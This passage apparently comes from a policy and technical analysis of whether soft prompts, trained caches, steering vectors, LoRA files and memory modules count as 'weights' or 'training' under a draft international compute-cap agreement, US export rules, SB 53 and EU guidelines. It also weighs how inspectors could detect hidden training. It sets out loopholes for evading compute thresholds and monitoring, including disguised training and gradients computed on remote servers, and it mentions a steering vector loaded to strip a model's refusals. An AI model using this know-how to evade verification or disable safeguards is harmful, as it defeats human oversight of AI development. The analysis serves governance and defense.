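| Soft prompt stored as new rows in the embedding table | Covered | Unclear: the file changes, but no original weight does |
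| Trained cache | Probably covered | Not covered |
| Steering vector in its own file | Covered | Not covered |
| Steering vector merged into an existing bias | Covered | Covered only if "weights" includes biases |
| Retriever | Covered as a network in its own right | Not covered |
| Memory module | Covered, with room to dispute the cap | Not covered |
| LoRA in its own file | Covered | Not covered until the developer merges it |

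The gap in the last row may be the most damaging in practice, because many developers keep a LoRA's trained matrices in a separate file and apply them while the model runs. A clause that covers only the base model's weights would exempt that training, though nobody disputes that it is fine-tuning.

Wei and colleagues' largest memory module was already far bigger than one of the frozen models they attached it to. Under the weights-only clause, a developer could attach a new model of any size, trained with any amount of computation, as long as the old model stayed unchanged. The cap on training would then not limit any developer willing to set up their software this way.

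Extending the clause to the weights of any model would fix the worst of these problems, because it would then cover retrievers, memory modules and the matrices of a separate LoRA. It would still leave out soft prompts, trained caches and steering vectors, which aren't weights in the sense of numbers that the network multiplies by its activations. Trained caches matter most of these three, because they can supply new knowledge and can contain more values than the base model has weights.

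### How much training the thresholds allow

Whether the agreement covers a method matters only if someone uses enough computation to reach a threshold. Below 10²² FLOP, Article IV lets anyone train without approval or oversight.

Training compute depends on N, the number of weights a model uses for each token, which in many large models is smaller than the total. If N is 100 billion, training external parameters at the model's input takes about 4N, or 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, and training all the active weights takes about 6N, or 6 × 10¹¹. Dividing each threshold by these figures gives the number of tokens a developer could process.

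| Threshold | What happens above it | Tokens at 4N, base model frozen | Tokens at 6N, all weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 25 billion | 17 billion |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on post-training | 250 billion | 167 billion |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all training | 2.5 trillion | 1.7 trillion |

A developer who freezes the base model can therefore process 1.5 times as many tokens under the same limit, even if the agreement fully covers external parameters. This assumes that the frozen model's computation counts towards the limit. The draft limits "training computation" without defining it, and a developer might try to count only the operations that update the external values, which for a soft prompt would be close to nothing. That reading would make the cap meaningless for small sets of parameters. It also leaves out the passes through the frozen model, which the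 optimisation requires.

For most of these methods, 25 billion tokens is a large amount of training data. Diaz used roughly 200 million tokens to train a cache, which would take 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a model with 100 billion active weights. A developer could therefore make about 125 such caches before their combined computation reached 10²² FLOP.

The next table compares actual experiments with the monitored threshold. The figures for the soft prompt and the steering vectors are upper limits that assume every chip ran throughout at the full speed of an H100, which is 990 trillion operations per second.

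| Experiment | Training computation, FLOP | Share of the 10²² threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Trained cache for LongHealth, 3-billion-parameter model | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ | 0.03% |
| REPLUG's retriever, including the frozen model's scoring | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.6% |
| Soft prompt for the largest T5, on BoolQ | Under 2.3 × 10²⁰ | Under 2.3% |
| Steering vectors, longest reinforcement-learning run | Under 6.9 × 10²¹ | Under 69% |
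| Memory module of 6.9 billion parameters | 1.2 × 10²² | 120% |

Only the memory module would have needed approval. The other four experiments were too small for the draft to regulate, whether or not it covers their methods. The steering-vector run used 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored.

These experiments used small models, however, and computation grows in proportion to the number of active weights. If the longest steering-vector run came anywhere near its upper limit, repeating it on a model with 100 billion active weights instead of 8 billion would use more than 10²² operations, and possibly close to 10²³. At that scale, whether inspectors had to approve the run would depend on the definition.

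The thresholds may also fall. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If the coalition lowered the monitored threshold at that rate, it would fall to the size of REPLUG's training run in about four years. The research restrictions are meant to slow this decline, so the thresholds might not have to fall so fast.

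The draft also lacks a rule for adding up the compute used in separate runs. A developer could train ten memory modules for ten subjects, each with 9 × 10²² FLOP, and attach them all to one model. Each run would need approval, but none would break the ban on post-training above 10²³ FLOP. The same gap exists for ordinary fine-tuning, which developers can split into stages, but external parameters make splitting easier because separate teams can train the parts at the same time. The parts may not work well together, though, as Hardalov and colleagues found with separately trained caches.

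### Whether sampling counts in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts and then trains on them. Generating them takes about 2N FLOP per token, on top of the 4N or 6N for training. The draft doesn't specify whether the generation compute counts towards the thresholds.

Suppose a developer uses 100,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each and 5,000 tokens per attempt. That makes 16 billion tokens. For the model with 100 billion active weights, the total depends on both choices:

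| What the developer trains | Training passes only | Training passes and sampling |
|---|---|---|
| External parameters, base model frozen | 6.4 × 10²¹ | 9.6 × 10²¹ |
| All weights | 9.6 × 10²¹ | 1.28 × 10²² |

The run needs approval only if the developer trains all the weights and sampling counts toward the threshold. Training steering vectors instead might give most of the same improvement while staying just under the threshold.

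The text gives good grounds for counting the samples as part of a training run. It defines a training run as a whole process and lists reinforcement learning and repeated self-play as examples, neither of which can work without generated samples. The samples also come from the latest version of the system, so the developer can't treat them as a finished dataset from somewhere else. But models also generate text in ordinary use, and according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its team's workshop papers, rules of this kind would not restrict running models that are already trained. A developer could generate the samples on separate machines and describe that work as inference.

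Whether to count sampling matters more when a developer discards most attempts. If only one generated token in four is used for training, sampling takes 8N operations per token trained on, compared with 4N for training when the base model is frozen. Leaving out sampling would then undercount the computation by two thirds.

Data made before training begins is a harder case. A developer could generate the questions and answers for a Cartridge weeks in advance, without stating a purpose. The draft lists data generation among the methods used to create frontier models but does not mention it in the definition of a training run. This suggests that a dataset made in advance would not count as part of the run, even though generating it may take much of the compute needed to produce a trained cache.

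### What the drafters could reply

The drafters expected to need changes. The agreement would create a Coalition Technical Body that could propose new technical definitions. The United States and China, the two initial members of its governing council, could each veto a new definition. MIRI says the technical body could update most definitions without a formal amendment. Adding that parameters include trained values "wherever they are stored" would settle most of the doubts about soft prompts and caches.

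The faster procedure would be less useful because it does not cover the definition of a training run. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the permitted size of chip clusters and the boundaries of restricted research for 30 days, after which the council would have to approve the changes. Lowering a threshold would not help if the disputed activity did not count as training. A country whose companies had come to depend on the loophole could also veto a permanent fix, so it would be better to settle the wording before the agreement takes effect.

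The November draft added a whitelist, which offers some further protection. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors would check the training code against it. The technical body could leave large memory modules off the list or allow them only under conditions. But the whitelist doesn't cover smaller runs, and it too depends on how the draft defines a training run.

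The research restrictions in Article VIII avoid this weakness because they apply to runs of any size. They cover improvements to training methods that would greatly raise general capabilities or dramatically cut the computation required. They also cover "training methods specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds in Article IV", which would describe a project that moved training into external parameters to escape the caps. The drafters' notes add that the ban should extend to advances in inference algorithms, so a developer could not easily escape it by calling a soft prompt or a cache an inference technique.

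The reach of these restrictions is less certain. Freezing the base model saves a third of the training computation, which is hardly dramatic. The draft also permits research on particular applications, such as medicine, and research on a cache of patient records would presumably qualify. Most importantly, researchers have already published the main methods, and a ban on new research would not stop anyone from using them.

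Enforcing the restrictions would also be difficult because research on these methods needs so little computation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers made about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models with around 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of the monitored threshold. Scher considers hardware of that size effectively impossible to detect reliably. The paper's options include reviewing training code for novel methods and restricting chips to approved models. The approval would have to cover any attached parameters as well as the base model, or a developer could load a new memory module into an approved system.

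The draft also covers old models that become more capable without further training of their weights. Article XIII lets the technical body test models made in declared training runs and recommend new thresholds. The drafters' notes say that a new prompting method might make an old AI perform much better, and that the technical body should keep track of such advances. Testing a model together with its soft prompts, caches and memories would reveal gains that a test of the base model alone would miss. However, the technical body could test only systems that developers had declared, and most of the experiments in the table were too small to require declaration.

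## Legal definitions of weights and parameters in the United States and Europe

No state has adopted the draft agreement, but governments have already defined weights, parameters and training for their own purposes. An American export rule from January 2025, California's SB 53 and the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI all use these terms. To compare them, suppose a company stores two files separately from a frozen model. One contains steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and the other is a trained cache made from a hospital's patient records.

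### Classification 4E091

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an interim rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, added classification 4E091 to the US list of export-controlled items. The entry covers the parameters of AI models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Exporters would need a licence to send these parameters anywhere, with some exceptions for low-risk destinations.

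A technical note defines parameters as "any value learned during training (e.g., network weights, biases, etc.)". Both files fit this definition because their values were learned through gradient descent, and the rule treats fine-tuning a finished model as training. The entry's heading also refers to parameters "for" a model, not "in" one, so a steering vector made for a particular base model fits that wording wherever the developer stores it.

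The note's next sentence adds that parameters are also known as model weights. This seems to extend "weights" to every learned value rather than limit "parameters" to the usual weight file, though an exporter could argue that nobody calls a cache a weight. The rule's introduction describes weights as numbers that give the results of some operations more influence than others. A steering vector doesn't fit that description, because the network simply adds it, but neither does a bias, which the definition lists. As under the draft agreement, a vector made by subtracting average activations would probably fall outside the definition.

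The rule also settles some counting questions that the draft agreement leaves open. The operations counted include the forward and backward passes through "all relevant layers", in both pretraining and any later training. The rule's worked example gives the usual 6N FLOP for each training example, which would be about 4N with frozen weights. The wording gives a developer little basis for omitting the passes through the frozen layers.

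If more than 10% of the operations involve training on unpublished synthetic data from a single model, the count includes the operations used to generate that data. If the model's parameters are also unpublished, the count also includes the operations used to train it.

This provision makes it difficult to present either file as a separate, small model. Suppose the base model is closed and took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, while the cache took only 10²⁰. The base model's operations would also count toward the cache's total, because the base model generated the questions and answers used to train the cache. The same applies to steering vectors trained on the model's own attempts at problems. The developer would have to argue instead that the file contains no AI model's parameters.

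4E091 excludes published parameters. It also excludes the parameters of a model derived from a published one, unless the additional training took more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the training operations, whichever is higher. With a frozen base model of 100 billion active weights, 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations would be enough to process about 62 trillion tokens, so steering vectors and caches for open models would be exempt in practice.

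Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found in a May 2026 decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, that the rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had not completed the steps needed to rescind it. The official record therefore contradicts the claim in Rozenshtein (2026), *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, that President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on taking office. GAO's decision concerned Congress's right to review the non-enforcement policy and did not consider what counts as a parameter. The law firm Pillsbury advises exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule.

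### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Commerce took another approach on 12 June 2026, when Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the AI company Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export of "the Mythos or Fable models", including access for foreign nationals inside the United States. Bloomberg News' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's main sentence. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. A second letter, on 26 June, let selected organisations use Mythos 5. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls at the end of the month, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

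The published extracts identify the models only by name and do not define "model" or mention weights or parameters. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the second letter, which refers to "Covered Models". The capital letters suggest a defined term, though it may just stand for the two names. The government had not released the first letter when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) appeared in June.

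Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the order might have controlled: the models' weights, their dangerous outputs, and all access to the running models. A control on weights alone would not have affected ordinary users, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Mayer Brown interprets the letter as covering remote access, although Commerce had advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. The firm says this is the first time Commerce has controlled an AI model itself instead of its weights or source code.

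If the order covered all access, it applied regardless of where Anthropic stored a model's trained values, because a foreign user of Fable 5 with steering vectors loaded would still be using Fable 5. It is less clear whether the order covered sending the separate files abroad. A steering vector file contains none of the base model's weights and does nothing without them, so sending it would be hard to describe as exporting Fable.

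Controls that name specific models also leave unclear how much a model can change before it counts as a different one. Bloomberg News describes Fable 5 as a version of Mythos that Anthropic had blocked from doing cybersecurity tasks, yet the second letter relaxed the controls on Mythos 5 and kept those on Fable 5.

The courts did not settle these questions. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order but dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could later publish a general control based on models' technical characteristics. Commerce would then have to decide whether a model includes the values that software loads alongside it.

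### SB 53: parameters "in a frontier model"

California's SB 53 imposes duties on developers of the most advanced models. It defines a model weight as a numerical parameter "in a frontier model" that training adjusts and that affects how the model turns inputs into outputs. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The legal database Counsel Stack reproduces both definitions.

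Training adjusted the values in both files, and both affect the model's outputs, so the doubt is whether both sets of values are "in" the model. The law defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which describes everything that runs together better than it describes a single weight file. On this reading, steering vectors are in the model whenever the software is adding them to the outputs of its layers. If the company stored the same vectors as biases in the weight file, they would clearly be in the model.

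The company's best reply would be that loading a file at run time only combines the model with other software. The law's definition of "deploy" lists that separately from modifying a frontier model.

That argument is stronger for the cache than for the steering vectors, because the cache replaces text the model would otherwise read, and the definition separates weights from the inputs they transform. But unlike ordinary input, the cache is trained by gradient descent. A court could reasonably decide that the steering vectors are model weights and the cache is not. It would be harder to argue that either file is "in" the model while it is stored unused on a disk.

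The compute count is worded differently and includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. The steering vectors were trained with reinforcement learning, and the law does not specify which values reinforcement learning must change. The compute used to train the vectors should therefore count even if they are not model weights.

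Because the cache came from distillation, its training can count only as fine-tuning or another material modification, and the law doesn't define "material". If the test is the effect on users, a cache of patient records could be material to a hospital and irrelevant to everyone else, whereas hardly any cache would qualify under a test based on the amount of computation.

This uncertainty would rarely change a model's status. A developer that has used 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations has 10²⁴ left before its model becomes a frontier model. Training one cache takes an estimated 8 × 10¹⁹ operations for a base model with 100 billion active weights, so the developer could train 12,500 caches before reaching the threshold. Caches that customers train probably would not count, because the text refers to modifications that the developer makes.

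The definition of a weight matters more when someone tampers with a model. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident includes unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights, if it leads to death or injury. Suppose an intruder loads a steering vector that stops a model from refusing dangerous requests, and a user then injures someone with the model's help. The original weights are unchanged, so the intruder has modified the weights only if the loaded vector counts as a weight and adding one counts as modification. The incident might qualify either way, because someone able to add a vector to a running model has probably gained access to its weights too.

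### The European Commission's one-third test

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their models and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. It does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address this but do not define "modification". A footnote describes fine-tuning as one way of modifying a model, so there must be others, which could include adding steering vectors or a cache.

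Under the guidelines, whoever modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

The threshold, a third of the original compute, is about 2ND for a model with N weights trained on D tokens. A modifier who trains all the weights reaches it after D/3 tokens, and one who freezes the base model reaches it after D/2. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier who froze the base model would reach the threshold after 7.5 trillion tokens.

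A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original compute uses fixed thresholds: a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. The table compares the European thresholds and the American exemption for open models with two examples of training on an 8-billion-parameter model, one for a cache and one for steering vectors. Training the cache on 200 million tokens, as in Diaz's reproduction, takes 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Sinii and colleagues' longest steering-vector run took at most 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOP.

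| Threshold | FLOP | Trained cache | Steering vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4E091: minimum for models derived from open ones | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 0.00003% | under 0.03% |
| EU: a third of the original compute, for the model above | 2.4 × 10²³ | 0.003% | under 3% |
| EU: original compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.0002% | under 0.21% |
| EU: original compute unknown, other models | 3.3 × 10²² | 0.02% | under 21% |

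Training either file would take far too little compute to make its developer a provider by this measure. But compute is only an indicator, and steering vectors that give a model most of the gains of reinforcement learning arguably change its capabilities significantly. The Commission chose the threshold because a modification of that size can be expected to bring a significant change, which doesn't rule out that a smaller one could do so too.

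The European Commission's *General FAQ* is firmer than the guidelines and presents the one-third figure as the test itself. A company could probably rely on that figure in practice, because the Commission bases its enforcement on its own interpretation. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

The compute count also depends on what is in the model. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". If a cache's values are not parameters in the model, the count for training it would be zero, however much computation it took. This argument is weaker for models with systemic risk, because their rule generally includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. That rule also includes compute used to generate non-public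 synthetic data, even samples the developer discards, and would presumably include attempts generated for reinforcement learning.

The American and European rules differ on whether a distilled model's training compute includes the compute that trained its teacher. The European Commission excludes it, even if teacher and student are the same model. For a cache trained on a closed model's own questions and answers, the American count would therefore include the base model's entire training compute, which the European count would exclude.

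The one-third test does not apply when the original provider trains the steering vectors or the cache. The Commission treats everything the provider does after the start of pretraining as development of the same model, so the provider's existing duties continue. The modifier can be harder to identify when a customer trains steering vectors through the provider's online service. The Commission suggests looking at who controls the model's weights, but that is a poor guide if the weights never change. Control of the steering vector file would be more informative.

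The Act's exemption for open-source models uses broader wording. It relieves providers of some duties if they publish a model's "parameters, including the weights", along with other information, and the model has no systemic risk. "Parameters" evidently covers more than weights here, so a company that published its base weights but withheld the steering vectors behind its advertised scores might not qualify. The exemption rests on the idea that open models are transparent, which supports this reading.

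### Preventing theft, controlling exports and assigning duties

How these words should be read depends on the rule's purpose. A rule against theft should cover a file according to what a thief could do with it. Steering vectors are useless without the base model, but someone who had the model could use them to get most of the benefit of reinforcement learning without paying for the training. The cache needs protection whether or not the law calls its values weights, because anyone with the right base model could query it for information about the patients. A broad definition does little harm here, since it only requires a company to guard a few more files.

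The same breadth could be burdensome in an export rule. If the base model was closed and large enough, a literal reading of 4E091 would require the hospital to get a licence before sending its cache to a clinic abroad, unless an exception applied, even though the cache adds only information about patients to the model. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the rule to keep the most advanced models away from countries of concern, and it deliberately placed no new restrictions on online access. That purpose supports controlling steering vectors that carry part of a frontier model's training and exempting caches of ordinary documents, but the definition of parameters does not distinguish between them.

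Some caches might need a licence because of what they contain. Export law, as quoted by Mayer Brown, defines technology as "information, in tangible or intangible form", that is necessary to develop, produce or use certain items. A cache trained on the manual for a restricted chip-making machine could meet that definition even if its values were not parameters. The June order had a different aim, since Lutnick said officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models (Reuters, 2026). Controlling access to the complete running system makes more sense for that aim than classifying its files.

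Legal duties have to fall on the party with the relevant knowledge. The company that trained the steering vectors knows what data it used and can test the result, while the original provider may not know that the vectors exist. This is a good reason to treat external parameters as a modification, wherever the company stores them. The Commission limits a new provider's documentation duties to the modification itself, so the burden would be smaller than for a whole model. But a threshold low enough to include influential steering vectors would also include many harmless adaptations, unless it were based on the change in capability instead of compute.

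No court or agency appears to have decided whether a separate steering vector file or trained cache counts as a weight or parameter under any of these texts. The Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies.

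## What inspectors could observe when the base weights stay fixed

Suppose a data centre declares that it runs one registered model and trains nothing. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let inspectors check this continuously, on site, at any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Article VII lists possible methods, including cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, functions built into the chips, and declarations of each workload, which inspectors could test by rerunning it. Training external parameters would contradict the data centre's declaration, but the draft would require approval for such training only above 10²² FLOP.

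Inspectors could compare a fingerprint of the weights with the registered one, monitor the chips for signs of training, and regenerate a sample of recorded outputs on hardware they trust. The table shows what they should find, with separate entries for training external parameters and for using them afterwards, because the two look different to inspectors.

| Check | Ordinary use | Training all weights | Training external parameters | Using them afterwards |
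|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the weights | Match | Mismatch | Match | Match |
| Monitoring the chips | Forward passes only | Backward passes, stored activations, large optimiser state | Backward passes, stored activations, often little optimiser state | Forward passes only |
| Re-running outputs | Match | Mismatch once the new weights are in use | Match | Mismatch, unless the record includes the trained values |

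### Fingerprints of the weights

A fingerprint here is a cryptographic hash, a short number that software computes from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash, so inspectors can compare two copies of a model without seeing the weights. They need a registered hash for each number format the data centre uses, because rounding the weights to fewer bits creates a different file.

The hash of a file on disk doesn't show what the chips have loaded. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that firmware on the chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. Developers would keep records showing how training had produced those weights, and regulators would track the supply of chips. If someone trained a soft prompt, every snapshot of the base weights would match the registered model, and the developer would have no weight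 change to account for. But a snapshot would reveal a LoRA merged into the weights, a steering vector merged into a bias or a soft prompt stored as extra rows of the embedding table.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed declaration. The operator would state whether each job is training or inference and which memory locations hold the model weights, training data and usage data. Software on the cluster would check these statements. A trained cache has no obvious place in this scheme because it is produced by gradient descent, like weights, but held in memory among the caches of users' conversations. A separate entry for external parameters, with a hash of each file, would solve this.

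A limited version of such certificates already exists, but Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current AI chips are robust enough to rely on against a determined state.

### Signs of a backward pass

Inference discards each hidden state once the next layer has used it, but training has to keep activations for the backward pass or recompute them. If the software saves one hidden state per layer and recomputes the rest, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model stores 32 × 4,096 numbers for each token, or 256 kilobytes at 16 bits. That is twice what its key-value cache stores per token, and it is the same however many values the developer is training. A server with many users also fills its memory, so inspectors would need to know what the memory contains as well as how full it is.

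Optimiser state is a much less reliable sign. Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Petals* that fine-tuning all of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, takes almost 3 terabytes for the weights, gradients and optimiser state, or about 17 bytes per trained value. At the same rate, fine-tuning all of an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 136 gigabytes, while training a soft prompt of 100 vectors would take about 7 megabytes and a full set of steering vectors about 2 megabytes. Only a large trained cache or memory module would use enough memory for inspectors to notice.

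The computation also differs less from inference than it does when all the weights are trained. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that a backward pass uses extra energy however an operator schedules it. Freezing the base model roughly halves the computation in that pass, which leaves less extra energy to detect.

Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier on nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current flowing into a chip, which an inspector can do without trusting the chip's own readings. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) also measured current, but fitted a monitor only to recordings of declared work, so that it would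 flag anything unfamiliar.

| Study | Hardware | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine types of Nvidia chip | 98.9% of training runs | 3.06% of other runs |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work | Included in the accuracy figure |
| Kimpson | One H200 | At least 99.9% of five-second windows | 0.6% of windows while generating text, 0.1% while idle |

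None of the reported tests involved a soft prompt, a trained cache or a steering vector. The closest case is LoRA, which also trains few values while the base weights stay frozen. Detection was weakest for LoRA when the researchers disguised the training. According to Kimpson, it fell to 43% in one of Rahman and Tajdari's tests and to between 48% and 88% in Gargiulo and Kulp's. A further test that looked for each optimiser update brought Gargiulo and Kulp's detection rate back to at least 98%. Training a steering vector would leave less to detect, since updating 131,072 values is about 60,000 times less work than updating 8 billion.

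When training is rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. If one of a data centre's 1,000 jobs is training, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would probably flag it, along with about 31 jobs that aren't. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. At that rate, 1,000 chips would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day, though a single alarm is too little data for a good estimate. An alarm from either system is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that training took place.

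Kimpson's results also show that detection depends heavily on a complete declaration. After learning three kinds of declared work (generating text, reading prompts and idling), the monitor detected all 188 periods of training in a day of recordings, usually within about three seconds. A version that had learned only text generation was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time, which an inspector would notice immediately. Another version was fitted to recordings without idling, but its alarm threshold was set using recordings that included it. This version raised no alarms, so it missed all 188 periods.

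Inspectors can catch that mistake by running a training job themselves. The working monitor flagged every window of known training, while the faulty one flagged only 0.17% of them. Inspectors would also need to supervise the recordings and make sure they cover every permitted setup, since a model with a memory module attached may draw current in a different pattern from the model alone. Kimpson used a model with only 168 million parameters on a single chip, so the method still needs testing on large models spread over many chips.

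### Backward passes for parameters stored elsewhere

The values being trained can be stored on a different machine from the one that runs the backward pass. In Petals, a system for running large models over the internet, volunteers' servers each host some of the model's layers. A user training a soft prompt keeps its vectors and the optimiser on their own computer. The servers run the forward and backward passes through their layers and return the gradients to the user, who updates the vectors. Borzunov and colleagues explain that the servers never update their own parameters, so several users can train different prompts on the same servers at once.

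If a data centre took the servers' role, its weights would match the registered fingerprint, and inspectors would find neither optimiser state nor a file of trained values. They could still observe backward passes, stored activations and gradients leaving over the network. At 16 bits per value, the gradients for 100 vectors of width 4,096 total about 800 kilobytes per training example, far more than a typical text reply.

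The published detection rates don't cover this case. Kimpson, following Gargiulo and Kulp, counts a window as training only if it contains a complete optimiser step, and these servers don't run any. A monitor fitted to declared work might still flag the backward passes, but nobody appears to have tested this. The data centre should therefore declare whether it computes gradients for anyone, as well as whether it trains models itself.

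Even that would not be enough for a retriever such as REPLUG's, because the retriever learns from the base model's output probabilities and the base model runs only forward passes. Evidence of the training would have to come from wherever the retriever runs.

### Accounting for the chips' time

Inspectors can also ask whether the declared work explains how long the chips were busy. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. In one version, inspectors count the hours during which chips were active and compare them with the hours that the declared work should have taken:

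chip-hours explained = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 H100s all day, for a total of 24,000 chip-hours, and declares 3 × 10²² FLOP of inference. At peak speed, an H100 can do about 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. The declared work would account for about 21,000 chip-hours at 40% utilisation, leaving 3,000 unexplained, but for all of them at 35%. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the software, so a gap of this size would be weak evidence of undeclared work.

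The method detects large runs better than small ones. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²² FLOP takes about 7,000 chip-hours, or 29% of this data centre's day. Training one cache on 200 million tokens takes about 56 chip-hours, even if the base model has 100 billion active weights. That is 0.2% of the day, which is too small to detect given the uncertainty. Accounting therefore suits the draft's thresholds, but it could not confirm a declaration that no training takes place.

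The method counts computation regardless of which values change, which helps when the base weights stay fixed. It needs an independent measure of how long the chips were active. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes indicators of activity that work without trusted firmware or the manufacturer's counters.

Article VII would also allow limits on the bandwidth between chips. Chips that train a model together must combine their gradients, which come to 16 gigabytes per step for 8 billion weights at 16 bits. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes such limits as promising for allowing inference while blocking large training runs. But the gradients for a full set of steering vectors are only 256 kilobytes, so a bandwidth limit gives inspectors much less assurance that no one is training external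 parameters.

### Re-running recorded outputs

Once training is over, inspectors can observe only forward passes. They can test whether the registered model would produce the data centre's outputs. They take a recorded prompt and reply, run the same model on trusted hardware, and compare the results.

Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. This can change which token a model picks. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model answered one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and gave 80 different replies. An inspector who simply checks whether two runs match can therefore wrongly fail an honest operator, as *Hawkeye* (2026) also explains.

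Karvonen and colleagues allow for small differences caused by rounding. Many systems pick a token by adding random noise to each token's score and taking the highest total. If the operator records the seed that generated the noise, an inspector can reproduce it. Suppose the registered model scores "The" at 2.0 and "To" at 1.5, and the noise adds 0.1 and 0.3. The inspector computes totals of 2.1 and 1.8, and so expects "The". If a steering vector has raised the score of "To" by 1, the recorded reply will begin with "To", and the inspector notes the gap of 0.3 between the two computed totals. Averaging such gaps over many tokens separates real changes from rounding.

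With the right model and seed, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method almost perfectly identified models with weights rounded to 4 bits, using at most 300 tokens at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Rounding the key-value cache to 8 bits was harder to detect and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one of the three models, when the operator and the inspector used different chips, the method couldn't reliably detect a small change in sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. Karvonen and colleagues did not test external parameters. A steering vector that greatly improves a model's mathematics should be easier to detect than a rounded cache, but a weak one might not be.

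*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) removes the need for a tolerance for rounding differences by reproducing the rounding exactly. The inspector must know the type of chip, the exact weights, how the operator divided the model among chips, the software versions and the number of requests processed together at each step. With these fixed, repeated runs gave identical results, except in some models whose weights were stored as integers. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on ordinary processors. In a test on Qwen3-4B, it matched all 71 million intermediate values from an attention block.

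With exact matching, the comparison either passes or fails. The operator can store a hash of one hidden state near the end of the computation instead of every activation, because that state depends on almost everything before it. A steering vector or trained cache that altered the hidden state would change the hash.

Inspectors also need to re-run only a sample of the replies. If an undeclared steering vector affected 1% of replies, checking 300 at random would give a 95% chance of catching at least one. If it affected 0.1%, Cankaya calculates that 3,200 checks would give a 96% chance. Both figures assume that every false record fails the comparison and that the operator has recorded all the replies.

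### What the record has to include

Cankaya's list covers a model that takes ordinary text as input. If the data centre also uses a trained cache of patient records, an inspector cannot account for the answer from the registered model and the user's question alone. An honest operator who left the cache out of the record would fail the check, and an inspector who excused the mismatch could not tell this cache from any other. The list needs a separate addition for each kind of external parameter.

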